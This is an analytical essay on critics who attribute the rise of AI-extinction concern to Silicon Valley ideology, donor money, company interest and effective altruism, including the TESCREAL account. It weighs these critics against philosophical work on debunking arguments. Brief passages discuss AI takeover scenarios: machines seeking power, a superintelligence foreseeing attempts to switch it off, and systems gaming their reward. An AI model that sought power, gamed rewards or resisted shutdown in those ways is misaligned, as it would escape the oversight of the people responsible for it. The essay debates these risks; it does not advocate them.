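# Critical accounts that attribute the rise of AI risk to tech-elite ideology and wealth

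## What do critics say drove the rise of AI risk?

AI risk here means the danger that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It excludes harm that AI systems already do, such as discrimination by hiring software or police misuse of facial recognition. People who worry about AI risk mostly have future systems in mind, namely artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which would far outdo them.

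Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, starts a chronology of the idea of AI risk in 1863, when a newspaper writer in New Zealand predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of catastrophic outcomes in 1961, and in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine repeatedly improves itself. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis on the mathematics of learning machines, wrote that serious researchers had avoided discussing human-level AI for decades, and that "crackpots" had mostly filled the void.

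Between 2000 and 2017, researchers, institutions and the press came to treat AI risk as a serious subject, whether or not they agreed about its size. Critics doubt that evidence had much to do with this change. They attribute it to the beliefs of rich technologists, donors' money, the interests of AI companies, or a movement that trains and certifies its own experts. Most of these critics write from the left or from inside the technology industry, though Trump administration officials have made related charges since 2025.

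### The record from 2000 to 2023

Any explanation has to account for roughly this sequence.

- 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the organisation has called itself since 2013, the founders wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By 2003 Yudkowsky had decided that such an AI might not share human values, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem.
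- 2009: A panel of leading AI researchers, which the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had convened, met at Asilomar in California. Its chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control.
- 2012: The philosopher Huw Price, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the astrophysicist Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, as the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* recounts. They announced it before it had premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study*.
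- 2014: The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which became a bestseller and the standard book on the subject.
- 2015: AI researchers, company founders, economists and lawyers met in Puerto Rico from January 2 to 5, without journalists. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) names the institute itself, Tallinn and the Cambridge centre as the meeting's supporters. The institute, a think tank then less than a year old, also organised an open letter that called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and Elon Musk gave it $10 million for such research.
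- 2016: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, mostly at Google and OpenAI, published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which restated the worry as practical problems in machine learning, such as a system that finds a way to collect its reward without doing its task.
- 2017: A second Future of Life Institute conference produced the Asilomar principles, a set of guidelines for AI research. One of them asks for planning against catastrophic and existential risks.
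- 2023: Hundreds of researchers and executives, among them the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The shift between 2009 and 2015 most needs explaining. In 2009 the AAAI panel suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were, but six years later both its chairs sat on the organising committee in Puerto Rico. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for his talk there, Selman, one of the chairs, recalled that the 2009 warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as alarmist. He said a good fraction of researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. Critics need to show that their account explains the shift better than the ordinary explanation, which is progress in the technology.

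The 2015 letter also shows that AI risk could gain recognition without much agreement among researchers. Galef (2015), in *January 2015 Newsletter*, pointed to coverage in the BBC, the Financial Times and more than a dozen other outlets. But the letter asked only for research, and according to the accompanying paper on research priorities, researchers differed widely on how likely AI was to surpass people at most cognitive tasks. A researcher could sign the letter without expecting a catastrophe, and some presumably did.

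### The first critics

Non-technical objections followed within about eighteen months. In June 2016, in the New York Times' *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford complained that warnings by people like Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and "spawned a multitude of conferences", while discrimination was entering the algorithms already in use. In a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, Crawford wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, for whom a smarter machine was perhaps the biggest threat they could picture, while people who already faced bias had more immediate threats. Crawford belongs to the research community known as AI ethics, which concentrates on documented, present harms of AI systems. That October, *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016), published in the journal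 Nature, argued that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of deployed systems. Ryan Calo, a law professor, had spoken at the Puerto Rico meeting.

Nine days after the Nature article, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk in Zagreb, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), that criticised both the arguments for AI risk and the people who believe them. Cegłowski asked the audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who announce that a UFO is coming. One can take the "inside" view and weigh their arguments, or the "outside" view and notice that they look like a cult. Taking the inside view, Cegłowski objected, for example, that nobody can define intelligence well enough to say that a machine could maximise it, and that AI was succeeding by pouring data into fairly simple networks, which offer no obvious place for a program to rewrite itself. Taking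 the outside view, Cegłowski called the belief a religion for atheists, with a god, a devil, an urgent deadline and a need for money.

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an essay for BuzzFeed in December 2017, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that technologists feared a destructive AI because they had behaved like one. Musk had described an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang thought this was absurd as a forecast but saw in it a technology company, growing without limit and indifferent to what it destroyed. The blogger Scott Alexander replied a month later, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), that the resemblance is a reason to take the danger seriously. Facebook "knows" that its users value time with friends offline but has no incentive to act on that knowledge,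 and a superintelligence might likewise know what humans value and have no incentive to act on it. I think most readers would say Alexander has the stronger argument, at least on whether the danger is real, but his reply does not settle whether Chiang's guess about why technologists in particular find it vivid is right.

### Four explanations

Later critics have built on these early statements, and their accounts come down to four explanations.

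The ideological explanation starts with people in and around Silicon Valley who already expected technology to transform or replace humanity. Anyone who expects a machine with godlike powers has to ask whether it will be kind, so the hope comes with fear. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan also points to "extreme rationalism", a habit of favoring thought experiments over data. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres have given this explanation its best-known form, under the acronym TESCREAL.

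One explanation is that rich people pay for institutes, conferences and grants, and academics go where the grants are, even if they had no prior belief in AI risk. Elon Musk's $10 million gift is the obvious early case. Cambridge's CSER (2015) announced that most of the money would pay for technical AI research and that applicants from anywhere could apply, so it could draw in people who had never worked on the subject. Musk, however, described the researchers' concern as coming before his gift. In Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he pointed to the leading AI researchers who were calling safety important and said "I agree with them". That remark doesn't settle whether the researchers' concern came before his own, since he had called AI probably the biggest existential threat in October 2014, before their open letter came out.

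Critics also cite company interest as a motive. O'Sullivan argues that a firm that warns of its own product's terrible power impresses investors, presents itself as the only responsible builder, and makes routine regulation look trivial. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign-policy think tank, noted that OpenAI advertised future systems with "power beyond any technology yet created" and that the British prime minister referred to "superintelligent" AI after meeting the heads of AI companies. Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules meant to restrain them, often to keep competitors out. The two accounts are in tension, because in O'Sullivan's the companies want as little regulation as possible, while in the other they want rules burdensome enough to put a smaller rival out of business.

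The last explanation concerns effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Many of its members accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. On this view, if the future could hold a quadrillion people, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth as much, in expectation, as saving a billion lives. O’Sullivan describes the result as a pipeline in which the movement encourages its members to take jobs in government and the major laboratories, and organisations aligned with it publish reports and advise ministers. On this account, the experts who vouch for the danger are largely people the movement has trained.

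The acknowledgments in Leike's thesis illustrate such contact. Leike, who later led safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic, thanks MIRI for making workshops possible; MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford, among others, for travel money; and fellow students for recommending Yudkowsky's community blog LessWrong. Leike also thanks the Australian National University for a scholarship that removed all financial worries. A critic can fairly call this recruitment, but it is poor evidence that anyone paid for the conclusions.

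The four explanations can overlap. One session in Puerto Rico had Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and Selman as speakers, with Yudkowsky and a founder of DeepMind on the panel, so a critic can find ideology, money, company and movement all represented there. The explanations can also contradict one another. If executives spread the fear to sell their products, their private beliefs explain little, but if they are truly afraid, any help with sales is at most a side effect. Chiang recognized this in 2017 and judged the fear sincere. He reasoned that a company trying to distract the public from its business would have had Mark Zuckerberg issue the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was "pretty complacent about AI".

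Rich technologists also disagree about AI risk. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that the Google co-founder Larry Page dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist", and that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that "we should not resist succession" by machines. If the whole technology elite shared one ideology, it would have to account for both Musk's alarm and Page's indifference.

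The effective altruism movement and OpenAI came into open conflict in November 2023, when the company's board, two of whose members had ties to the movement, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, over a lack of candour. Staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. O'Sullivan concludes that profit was the aim all along. That may be right about OpenAI in 2023, but it is harder to reconcile with O'Sullivan's other thesis, that the idea of AI risk spreads because a movement has promoted it, unless the movement and the companies had different goals and each used the idea for its own.

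### Cause, distraction and falsity

Critics who offer these explanations often fail to distinguish three claims. The first is that ideology or money, rather than evidence, led to the recognition of AI risk. The second is that the concern distracts from harms that AI does now. The third, which some critics make, is that the concern is false because advanced AI does not threaten human survival.

O'Sullivan moves between claims about why talk of superintelligence spreads, what it distracts from, and whether it is true. O'Sullivan says it spreads because a rich movement has paid for it and introduced it to powerful people, and that it draws attention away from people such as the warehouse worker under algorithmic surveillance. O'Sullivan also says that universities that study superintelligence lend their authority to "speculative fiction". That sounds very much like a claim that the idea is false,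 although O'Sullivan writes near the end that nothing in the argument depends on whether AGI arrives.

Many people have held one of these claims without the others. As early as 2009, Horvitz and Selman's panel, which thought catastrophe unlikely, complained that futurists who dwelt on radical outcomes overlooked nearer challenges, but it did not blame ideology or donors. Pueyo, an ecologist in Barcelona who favours an economy without growth, by contrast accepts the danger. In Pueyo's thought experiment, superintelligent firms that serve the market perfectly end up with no use for human beings, including the rich. Pueyo objects to technologists' habit of treating this as an engineering problem and ignoring the economic system.

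The claims also need different evidence. To show that AI risk distracts from present harms, a critic has to compare budgets, laws or press coverage, and the comparison is less one-sided than it can sound. O'Sullivan grants that the EU's AI Act attempts to regulate present harms, and that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentions civil rights and labour, though it reserves its firmest duties for the largest models. To show that the concern is false, a critic needs arguments about AI itself, which Cegłowski classed as inside arguments. The claim about causes, which is the main subject here, depends on who believed what, who paid whom, and when.

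## How can an explanation by belief or money be tested?

Even if a critic proves that ideology and donors' money made AI risk respectable, the danger could still be real. The philosopher Maarten Boudry recalls in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) that German scientists under the Nazis were among the first to find that smoking causes cancer. Adolf Hitler, who detested smoking, personally gave money to an institute for research on the hazards of tobacco. When Western countries considered smoking bans much later, the tobacco industry was quick to bring up the Nazis, but the research was right even though ideology and a donor had helped it along.

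The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false solely by where it came from. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) gives the example of a politician who supports gun control only because a study shows that she would otherwise lose her seat. That doesn't make her wrong about gun control, and she wouldn't be right just because she supported it when doing so hurt her campaign. Similarly, a researcher who leaves a well-paid job to warn about AI has shown sincerity, but the warning may still be mistaken.

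### When an origin matters

Boudry thinks that a belief's origins often matter a good deal, and gives the Ouija board as an example. People at a séance rest their hands on a cup, and the cup spells out words. Everyone sincerely denies pushing it, but they are all doing so with tiny muscle movements that they don't notice. The séance is therefore no longer a reason to believe in ghosts, though this doesn't prove that there are none. For Boudry, the history of a belief is irrelevant only when there is solid independent evidence, as there is for smoking. Yudkowsky, one of the people whose beliefs the critics want to explain, takes a similar view in *The Genetic Fallacy*. People trust a chess computer's advice because they understand how it searches for moves, even though they can't evaluate all those moves themselves.

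The evidence for AI risk falls somewhere between the evidence for the harms of smoking and the evidence for séances. Nobody can count the victims of a superintelligence the way doctors counted lung cancers, so the case for AI risk depends on arguments about future systems and experiments on weaker ones. Most of the public has to rely on experts to judge both, so critics are right to ask where the experts got their views.

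*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) sets out the form that a legitimate argument from a belief's origins, which philosophers call a debunking argument, must take. It has two premises. The causal premise is that some process explains why a person believes a claim. The epistemic premise is that the process is "off track", meaning that its results don't depend on what is true. If both hold, the person's belief is unjustified. For example, someone who forms a belief by flipping a coin would have got the same answer whether or not the belief was true, and a doting mother who admires everything her son does would have admired him for doing the opposite.

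The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has some irrelevant causes in its history. Kahane remarks that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that doesn't weaken the theory of relativity. The premise requires that a process that doesn't follow the truth left no room for one that does. Kahane also considers a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if they did, Marx might have later looked for good reasons and kept his views because of them.

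A critic who shows that a student first heard of AI risk through a paid fellowship has found little more than an irrelevant cause of the student's belief. To debunk the belief, the critic would have to show that the arguments the student met there made no difference, and that the student would have accepted whatever conclusion came with the stipend. Some causes of a belief are also reasons for it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both explains the belief and supports it. Reading Bostrom's book might likewise be the whole cause of someone's worry and also a decent reason for it, depending on how good the book is.

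Philosophers disagree about how much weaker influences should trouble anyone. G. A. Cohen noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between two kinds of truth, while those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) argues that a discovery like Cohen's is sometimes evidence of error and sometimes harmless, and that no formula makes it easy to tell which. *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi, 2023) describes "gray cases", in which the origin of a belief is a reason to worry about it but not to abandon it. The beliefs of many AI safety researchers funded by donors who worry about AI risk are probably gray cases.

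Funding by itself doesn't establish bias either. Reutlinger (2020) defines sponsorship bias so that a study has it only if a financially interested sponsor paid for the study and its result is significantly and systematically wrong. A critic who uses this definition has to show that the result is wrong without relying on the funding, and so has to go back to the arguments about AI.

### Bloor's symmetry principle

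Sociologists of science have long explained scientific beliefs by social causes, and the best of them don't reserve such explanations for beliefs they dislike. David Bloor, of the University of Edinburgh, made this a rule called the symmetry principle. According to Kusch's *Scientific Realism and Social Epistemology*, the principle is that the same types of cause should explain both true and false beliefs.

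Kusch illustrates the principle with Steven Shapin's study of phrenology, the theory that the shape of a person's skull reveals their mental faculties. Shapin found that phrenology appealed to the rising middle class of early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. It divided the mind into 27 to 35 faculties, where older philosophers had counted six, and so made a growing variety of professions seem natural. But phrenologists were also curious about the brain, and they were the first to recognise that its grey and white matter have distinct functions. Shapin used class interest to partly explain both their true and their false beliefs. Similarly, showing that the idea of AI risk suits the self-image of Silicon Valley engineers would not settle which of their beliefs are correct.

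Bloor told Briatte (2007), in *Interview with David Bloor*, that symmetry means "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs, not that they are equally valid. He also rejected the idea that evidence has no influence on scientists. Some philosophers still think the principle is too strong. Kusch reports Nick Tosh's objection that the existence of electrons can help to explain why a physicist believes in them, but no such fact can explain a false belief. A future AI catastrophe can't cause anyone's present belief, but Tosh points out that a prediction and the event it predicts can share a cause, as today's atmosphere causes both today's forecast and tomorrow's rain. Similarly, if present AI systems have features that will make later ones dangerous, researchers who notice those features may be worried for good reason. An explanation that considers only money and ideology leaves out this possible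 cause.

### Four tests

These ideas suggest four tests for any account of why AI risk gained recognition.

- Timing: did the cause come before the effect? Musk's gift in 2015 can't explain why I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965.
- Direction: would the cause produce fear of AI and not enthusiasm for it? Tobacco companies had a financial interest in smoking, and it led them to deny the danger.
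- Absence: did recognition also appear where the cause was missing? Scientists would have discovered the harm of smoking even if the Nazi party had never existed.
- Symmetry: would the same reasoning explain away the opposite view? If owning shares in an AI company discredits an executive who warns of catastrophe, it also discredits one who laughs at the idea.

An account can fail one of these tests and still be partly right. Musk's money came too late to start the worry about AI risk, but it could have paid for its later growth. The direction test also has exceptions. In remarks published by the National Academies, the epidemiologist David Michaels described a newsletter that the tobacco industry sent to physicians, with stories such as "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men". One expects a company to play down a danger in its product, so a critic who thinks that AI companies play it up has to explain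 what they gain by it.

For the absence test, a researcher counts as independent if they had no job, grant or membership linking them to the movement or to an AI company when they took up the concern. This definition is imperfect, since someone who never took a donor's money may have read a book that a donor helped pay for. But people can read a book and disagree with it, as many of Bostrom's readers did.

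Kahane points out that both sides of a dispute may have beliefs that can be debunked. An academic who studies present harms competes with AI safety researchers for grants and attention, so has a motive to call their subject science fiction. If motives are enough to dismiss one side, both sides can be dismissed, and that doesn't help anyone find out whether AI is dangerous.

### What a funding tie does to testimony

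People often argue that because so many eminent researchers are worried about AI, the worry must have some basis. Klement discusses arguments of this type, which infer that a belief is true because its truth would best explain why someone holds it. A critic can reply without fallacy by offering a better explanation, such as that the researchers' salaries depend on the belief. That defeats the appeal to the researchers' authority, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

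An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20% probability that the risk is real, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A group whose donors expect it to endorse the risk then does so. Because it would very likely have done so even if the risk weren't real, its endorsement is only 1.2 times as likely if the risk is real as if it isn't. Multiplying the odds by 1.2 gives 0.3, a probability of about 23%. If the endorsement instead came from independent researchers and was 3 times as likely if the risk is real, the odds would become 0.75, a probability of about 43%.

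Someone who thought the group was independent, and later learned who paid it, should lower their estimate from 43% to 23%. This drop only cancels most of an increase that the person should not have made, though it can feel like evidence against the risk. The endorsement could push the probability below the original 20% only if the group were more likely to endorse the risk when it is not real than when it is. Klement calls such a source "anti-reliable" and thinks that they are rare. Even a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right about half the time.

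Critics have a better point about the number of signatures. If ten funded groups endorsed the claim of AI risk, and each endorsement were separate evidence, multiplying the odds by 1.2 ten times would raise the probability from 20% to about 61%. But if all ten signed because the same donor supports them, their endorsements count for little more than one. The strength of this evidence therefore depends heavily on how many endorsers reached their view separately.

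None of this shows whether the arguments for AI risk are correct. If a paid researcher publishes a proof or an experiment, others can check the proof or repeat the experiment, and their results do not depend on who funded the original work.

### How philosophers have answered the dismissals

In June 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand, and wrote that the spectre of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, replied that they had ignored the basic safety principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price's example is the space shuttle Challenger. The night before its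 launch in 1986, engineers warned that cold could make its rocket seals fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled", managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. Price suggests that when the whole species is at stake, commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights is only a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

Price advises decision-makers to disregard attacks on the motives of people who give warnings, unless the attacks bear on the credibility of the advice. Critics of AI risk would reply, with some reason, that theirs do. The Challenger engineers had designed the part they were worried about, whereas Price concedes that AI experts have a much less direct link to a machine that doesn't yet exist. But even a successful attack on the experts' credibility can't lower the probability as much as the critics need. In the invented example, someone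 who ignored every endorsement would still put it at 20%, far above one in 10 million.

Price's case is weakest on where such starting probabilities come from. He accepts that a principle like his could prohibit almost anything if people had to guard against every imaginable disaster, but he answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. Many of the people who claim them, however, are the ones whose judgement the critics question. Price himself co-founded the Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, which is a reason to give his word less weight but does not affect his argument about the seals.

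Other philosophers have looked at the dismissals in more detail. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct three that often appear in the media. They note that sceptics include Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, so company executives have argued on both sides. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute.

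The first argument is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by attracting investment, letting executives dominate policy debates, and turning companies' and politicians' attention to the future. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each claimed effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the worry. They also point out that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, which seems fair, though a handful of bills is a poor measure of attention. Researchers have since tested the question by experiment.

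Another argument is that AI endangers humanity only through human failings, such as carelessness or malice, so there is little need to study scenarios in which machines take over. Swoboda and colleagues answer that researchers may have to study those scenarios to find out which failings matter most. The claim also becomes trivial if every accident counts as a human failing.

The last argument is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised, "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues reply that people might not recognise the danger in time or agree to stop. They note that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. They also argue that a superintelligence would foresee attempts to switch it off. This point is less convincing because it assumes abilities that many sceptics doubt any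 machine will have.

Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly work that developed the sceptics' case rigorously. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, develops it without relying on anyone's motives. A leading argument for AI risk is that power helps with almost any goal, so machines with many different goals would seek it. Thorstad objects that something can be useful to an agent without the agent doing whatever it takes to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that machines would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it, and Thorstad finds that the main arguments don't show this.

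Some of Thorstad's evidence is thin. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence trying to cure cancer, and its answer was no. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is a poor guide to what a far more powerful system would do. But Thorstad's distinction between finding power useful and seizing it at any cost doesn't depend on that answer, and people who believe in the danger need to address the distinction.

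## What does the TESCREAL account claim?

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms and says Google fired her for her concerns about language models. Émile Torres is a philosopher who spent about a decade among longtermists before turning against them. In April 2024 they published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in the online journal First Monday, having used the acronym since 2023. They wanted to know why companies are trying to build AGI at all. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, words the question as "How did AGI come to be a dominant goal in AI?"

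Gebru and Torres started using the acronym to save words. Gebru had proposed a paper on eugenic thinking in the AGI movement, and they found that they could hardly name anyone without digressing to explain the person's affiliations. In a 2023 public conversation, published by Truthdig as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres gave the example of Nick Bostrom, who is a transhumanist, took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, expects a singularity, is close to the leading modern cosmist and helped found longtermism. Bostrom's institute at Oxford also shared offices for years with the main effective altruist organisation.

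### The seven movements

The letters follow roughly the order in which the movements appeared. Most of the dates and texts here come from Globaia's digest of the paper for general readers.

- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to re-engineer their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman". The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, and a movement formed in the late 1980s.
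- Extropianism was the first organised form of transhumanism, with a libertarian faith in free markets and growth without limit. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1988.
- Singularitarianism is the belief that self-improving AI will bring about a "Singularity", after which change becomes too fast to comprehend, and that people should help it along. Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made the idea popular.
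- Cosmism, in its modern form, comes from *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who expects people to merge with machines, spread to the stars and learn to engineer space and time.
- Rationalism is the community around LessWrong, the blog that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members try to reason better with the help of probability theory and the study of biases.
- Effective altruism began with global poverty, and many of its members later turned to AI. The philosopher William MacAskill co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2011.
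- Longtermism grew out of effective altruism and got its name in 2017. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) is its best-known book.

### The argument in steps

The paper combines a history of ideas with a complaint about engineering. In order, its argument runs roughly like this:

1. The seven movements share ancestors, members and expectations, closely enough to count as one bundle.
2. The bundle promises a posthuman utopia, and a superintelligent AGI is the most direct way to get there.
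3. People from the bundle founded, funded or inspired the organisations that set out to build AGI.
4. The bundle is therefore a main reason why AGI became a goal of the AI field.
5. The bundle descends from Anglo-American eugenics and has kept its attitudes, so the race to AGI carries them too, and marginalised groups bear most of the harm.
6. Nobody can properly test a system that has no defined purpose, so the attempt to build AGI produces unsafe products.
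7. Companies describe the attempt as a way to keep humanity safe, and this helps them avoid answering for the harm.

Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. Someone who rejects the entire history they trace from eugenics to AGI could still accept this advice, because whether a system can be tested for safety doesn't depend on who first wanted AGI or why.

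According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres drew on three kinds of material: the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations of projects and money, and scholarship on eugenics, transhumanism and related history. Their method, much like that of historians of ideas, can establish that influential people held certain beliefs, but not how common those beliefs are among the thousands of people who build AI. Gebru and Torres allow for this by writing that some people who work on AGI may not notice how close they are to these communities, and that the ideologies can drive the race even though not everyone in it subscribes to them.

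### Why they count seven movements as one

Gebru and Torres give four reasons for grouping the TESCREAL ideologies together: common roots and overlapping membership, a shared expectation of paradise or doom, shared discriminatory attitudes, and influence.

Gebru and Torres trace the roots of the TESCREAL ideologies to eugenics, which they divide into two waves. The first wave began with Francis Galton, who wrote in the wake of Darwin, and Jaiswal dates its decline to the 1970s. Its supporters wanted people with "desirable" traits to have more children and people they considered unfit to have fewer or none, which would change a population over many generations. The second wave emerged in the 1990s, when genetic engineering and other biotechnology made it conceivable to improve a person within a single generation. Second-wave eugenicists say that individuals should choose such improvements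 freely. They also say they have nothing in common with the old movement, a claim Gebru and Torres doubt.

Transhumanism connects the two waves. Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres said in the Truthdig conversation that eugenicists who hoped to breed the best possible humans came to wonder why they should stop at humans. Gebru said she had expected an indirect link between eugenics and AGI and was surprised to find a direct one. The cosmist Goertzel, who wanted to create what he called transhuman AGI, helped produce the first book on AGI, published in 2007.

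This evidence shows a line of descent, and Gebru and Torres also argue that the old attitudes survive. They cite messages from 1996 on the Extropians' mailing list in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence. In 2002 Bostrom published a list of existential risks that included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children than more intelligent people. According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a score for its members that deducted points for an IQ below 120. These examples are evidence about some prominent people and one organisation. But Gebru and Torres call the attitudes "pervasive", and a collection of quotations, however offensive, is weak evidence of what most members of seven movements think.

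The expectation of paradise or doom matters most for AI risk. In the writings that Gebru and Torres examine, an AGI would solve all our problems if it had the right values and would by default destroy us if it didn't. Gebru and Torres call utopia and apocalypse two sides of the same coin, because either would require a machine with nearly unlimited power. Torres, who grew up in an evangelical church, compares the bundle to a religion. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres likens the singularity to the Rapture and freezing corpses for later revival to the resurrection.

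Influence is an odd reason to treat several movements as one, because it explains why they matter without showing that they belong together. Still, the people Gebru and Torres list are influential. They include Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Altman, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who for a while described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList".

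It is less clear who counts as a TESCREAList. In a June 2023 Truthdig essay, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. Someone who reads LessWrong and gives money for malaria nets through an effective altruist charity would meet the looser definition without having any opinion about posthumans. Critics such as Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, dispute that the seven movements amount to one ideology.

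### A system with no defined purpose

In the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, Gebru and Torres contrast AGI with systems with specific applications, which engineers can evaluate by standard principles. For example, a hospital that buys a program to find tumours in X-rays can test it on X-rays that doctors have already diagnosed, and return it if it misses too many tumours. A company that offers a system for every task has no such set of test cases, and can't tell its customers what they shouldn't use the system for.

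The people building AGI also disagree about what it is. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* collects their conflicting definitions, including the one in OpenAI's charter, which refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, in *Unsocial Intelligence*, found that definitions of AGI rest on incompatible values. Several people who take AI risk seriously have since tried to settle on a definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) has 33 authors, including Tallinn and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. But an agreed definition wouldn't fully answer Gebru and Torres, because a measure of a system's capability is little help in predicting what people will do with it.

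The question has become more pressing since they wrote. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's leaders and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia spoke openly of the arrival of AGI.

The argument works well against any company that declares a general system safe for all uses, but it does less to show that every such system must be unsafe. Electricians test the wiring of a house for particular dangers, such as shocks and fire, without knowing what the owner will plug in. AI developers also test for particular dangers. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, describes how their safety frameworks set thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction, for cyberattacks and for loss of control. Most of these frameworks have no threshold for racial discrimination, though, so the companies are choosing which dangers to test for,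 which is close to Gebru and Torres's complaint.

People who fear a catastrophe largely agree that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Yudkowsky wants governments to shut down the most advanced AI research. Gebru and Torres have different reasons for wanting researchers to give up on AGI, but the practical result for AGI would be much the same.

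The claim about accountability is harder to assess. Gebru and Torres write that builders of AGI use the language of safety to escape responsibility for present harm. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru mentioned the Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's outputs. One of them said he had lost his family after just five months because of the work's effect on his mental state. Meanwhile, OpenAI was announcing a large group to work on AGI alignment. The example shows that a company can talk about saving humanity while treating workers badly, but not that the talk protected the company. The Wall Street Journal still reported on the workers.

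### From the AGI race to AI risk

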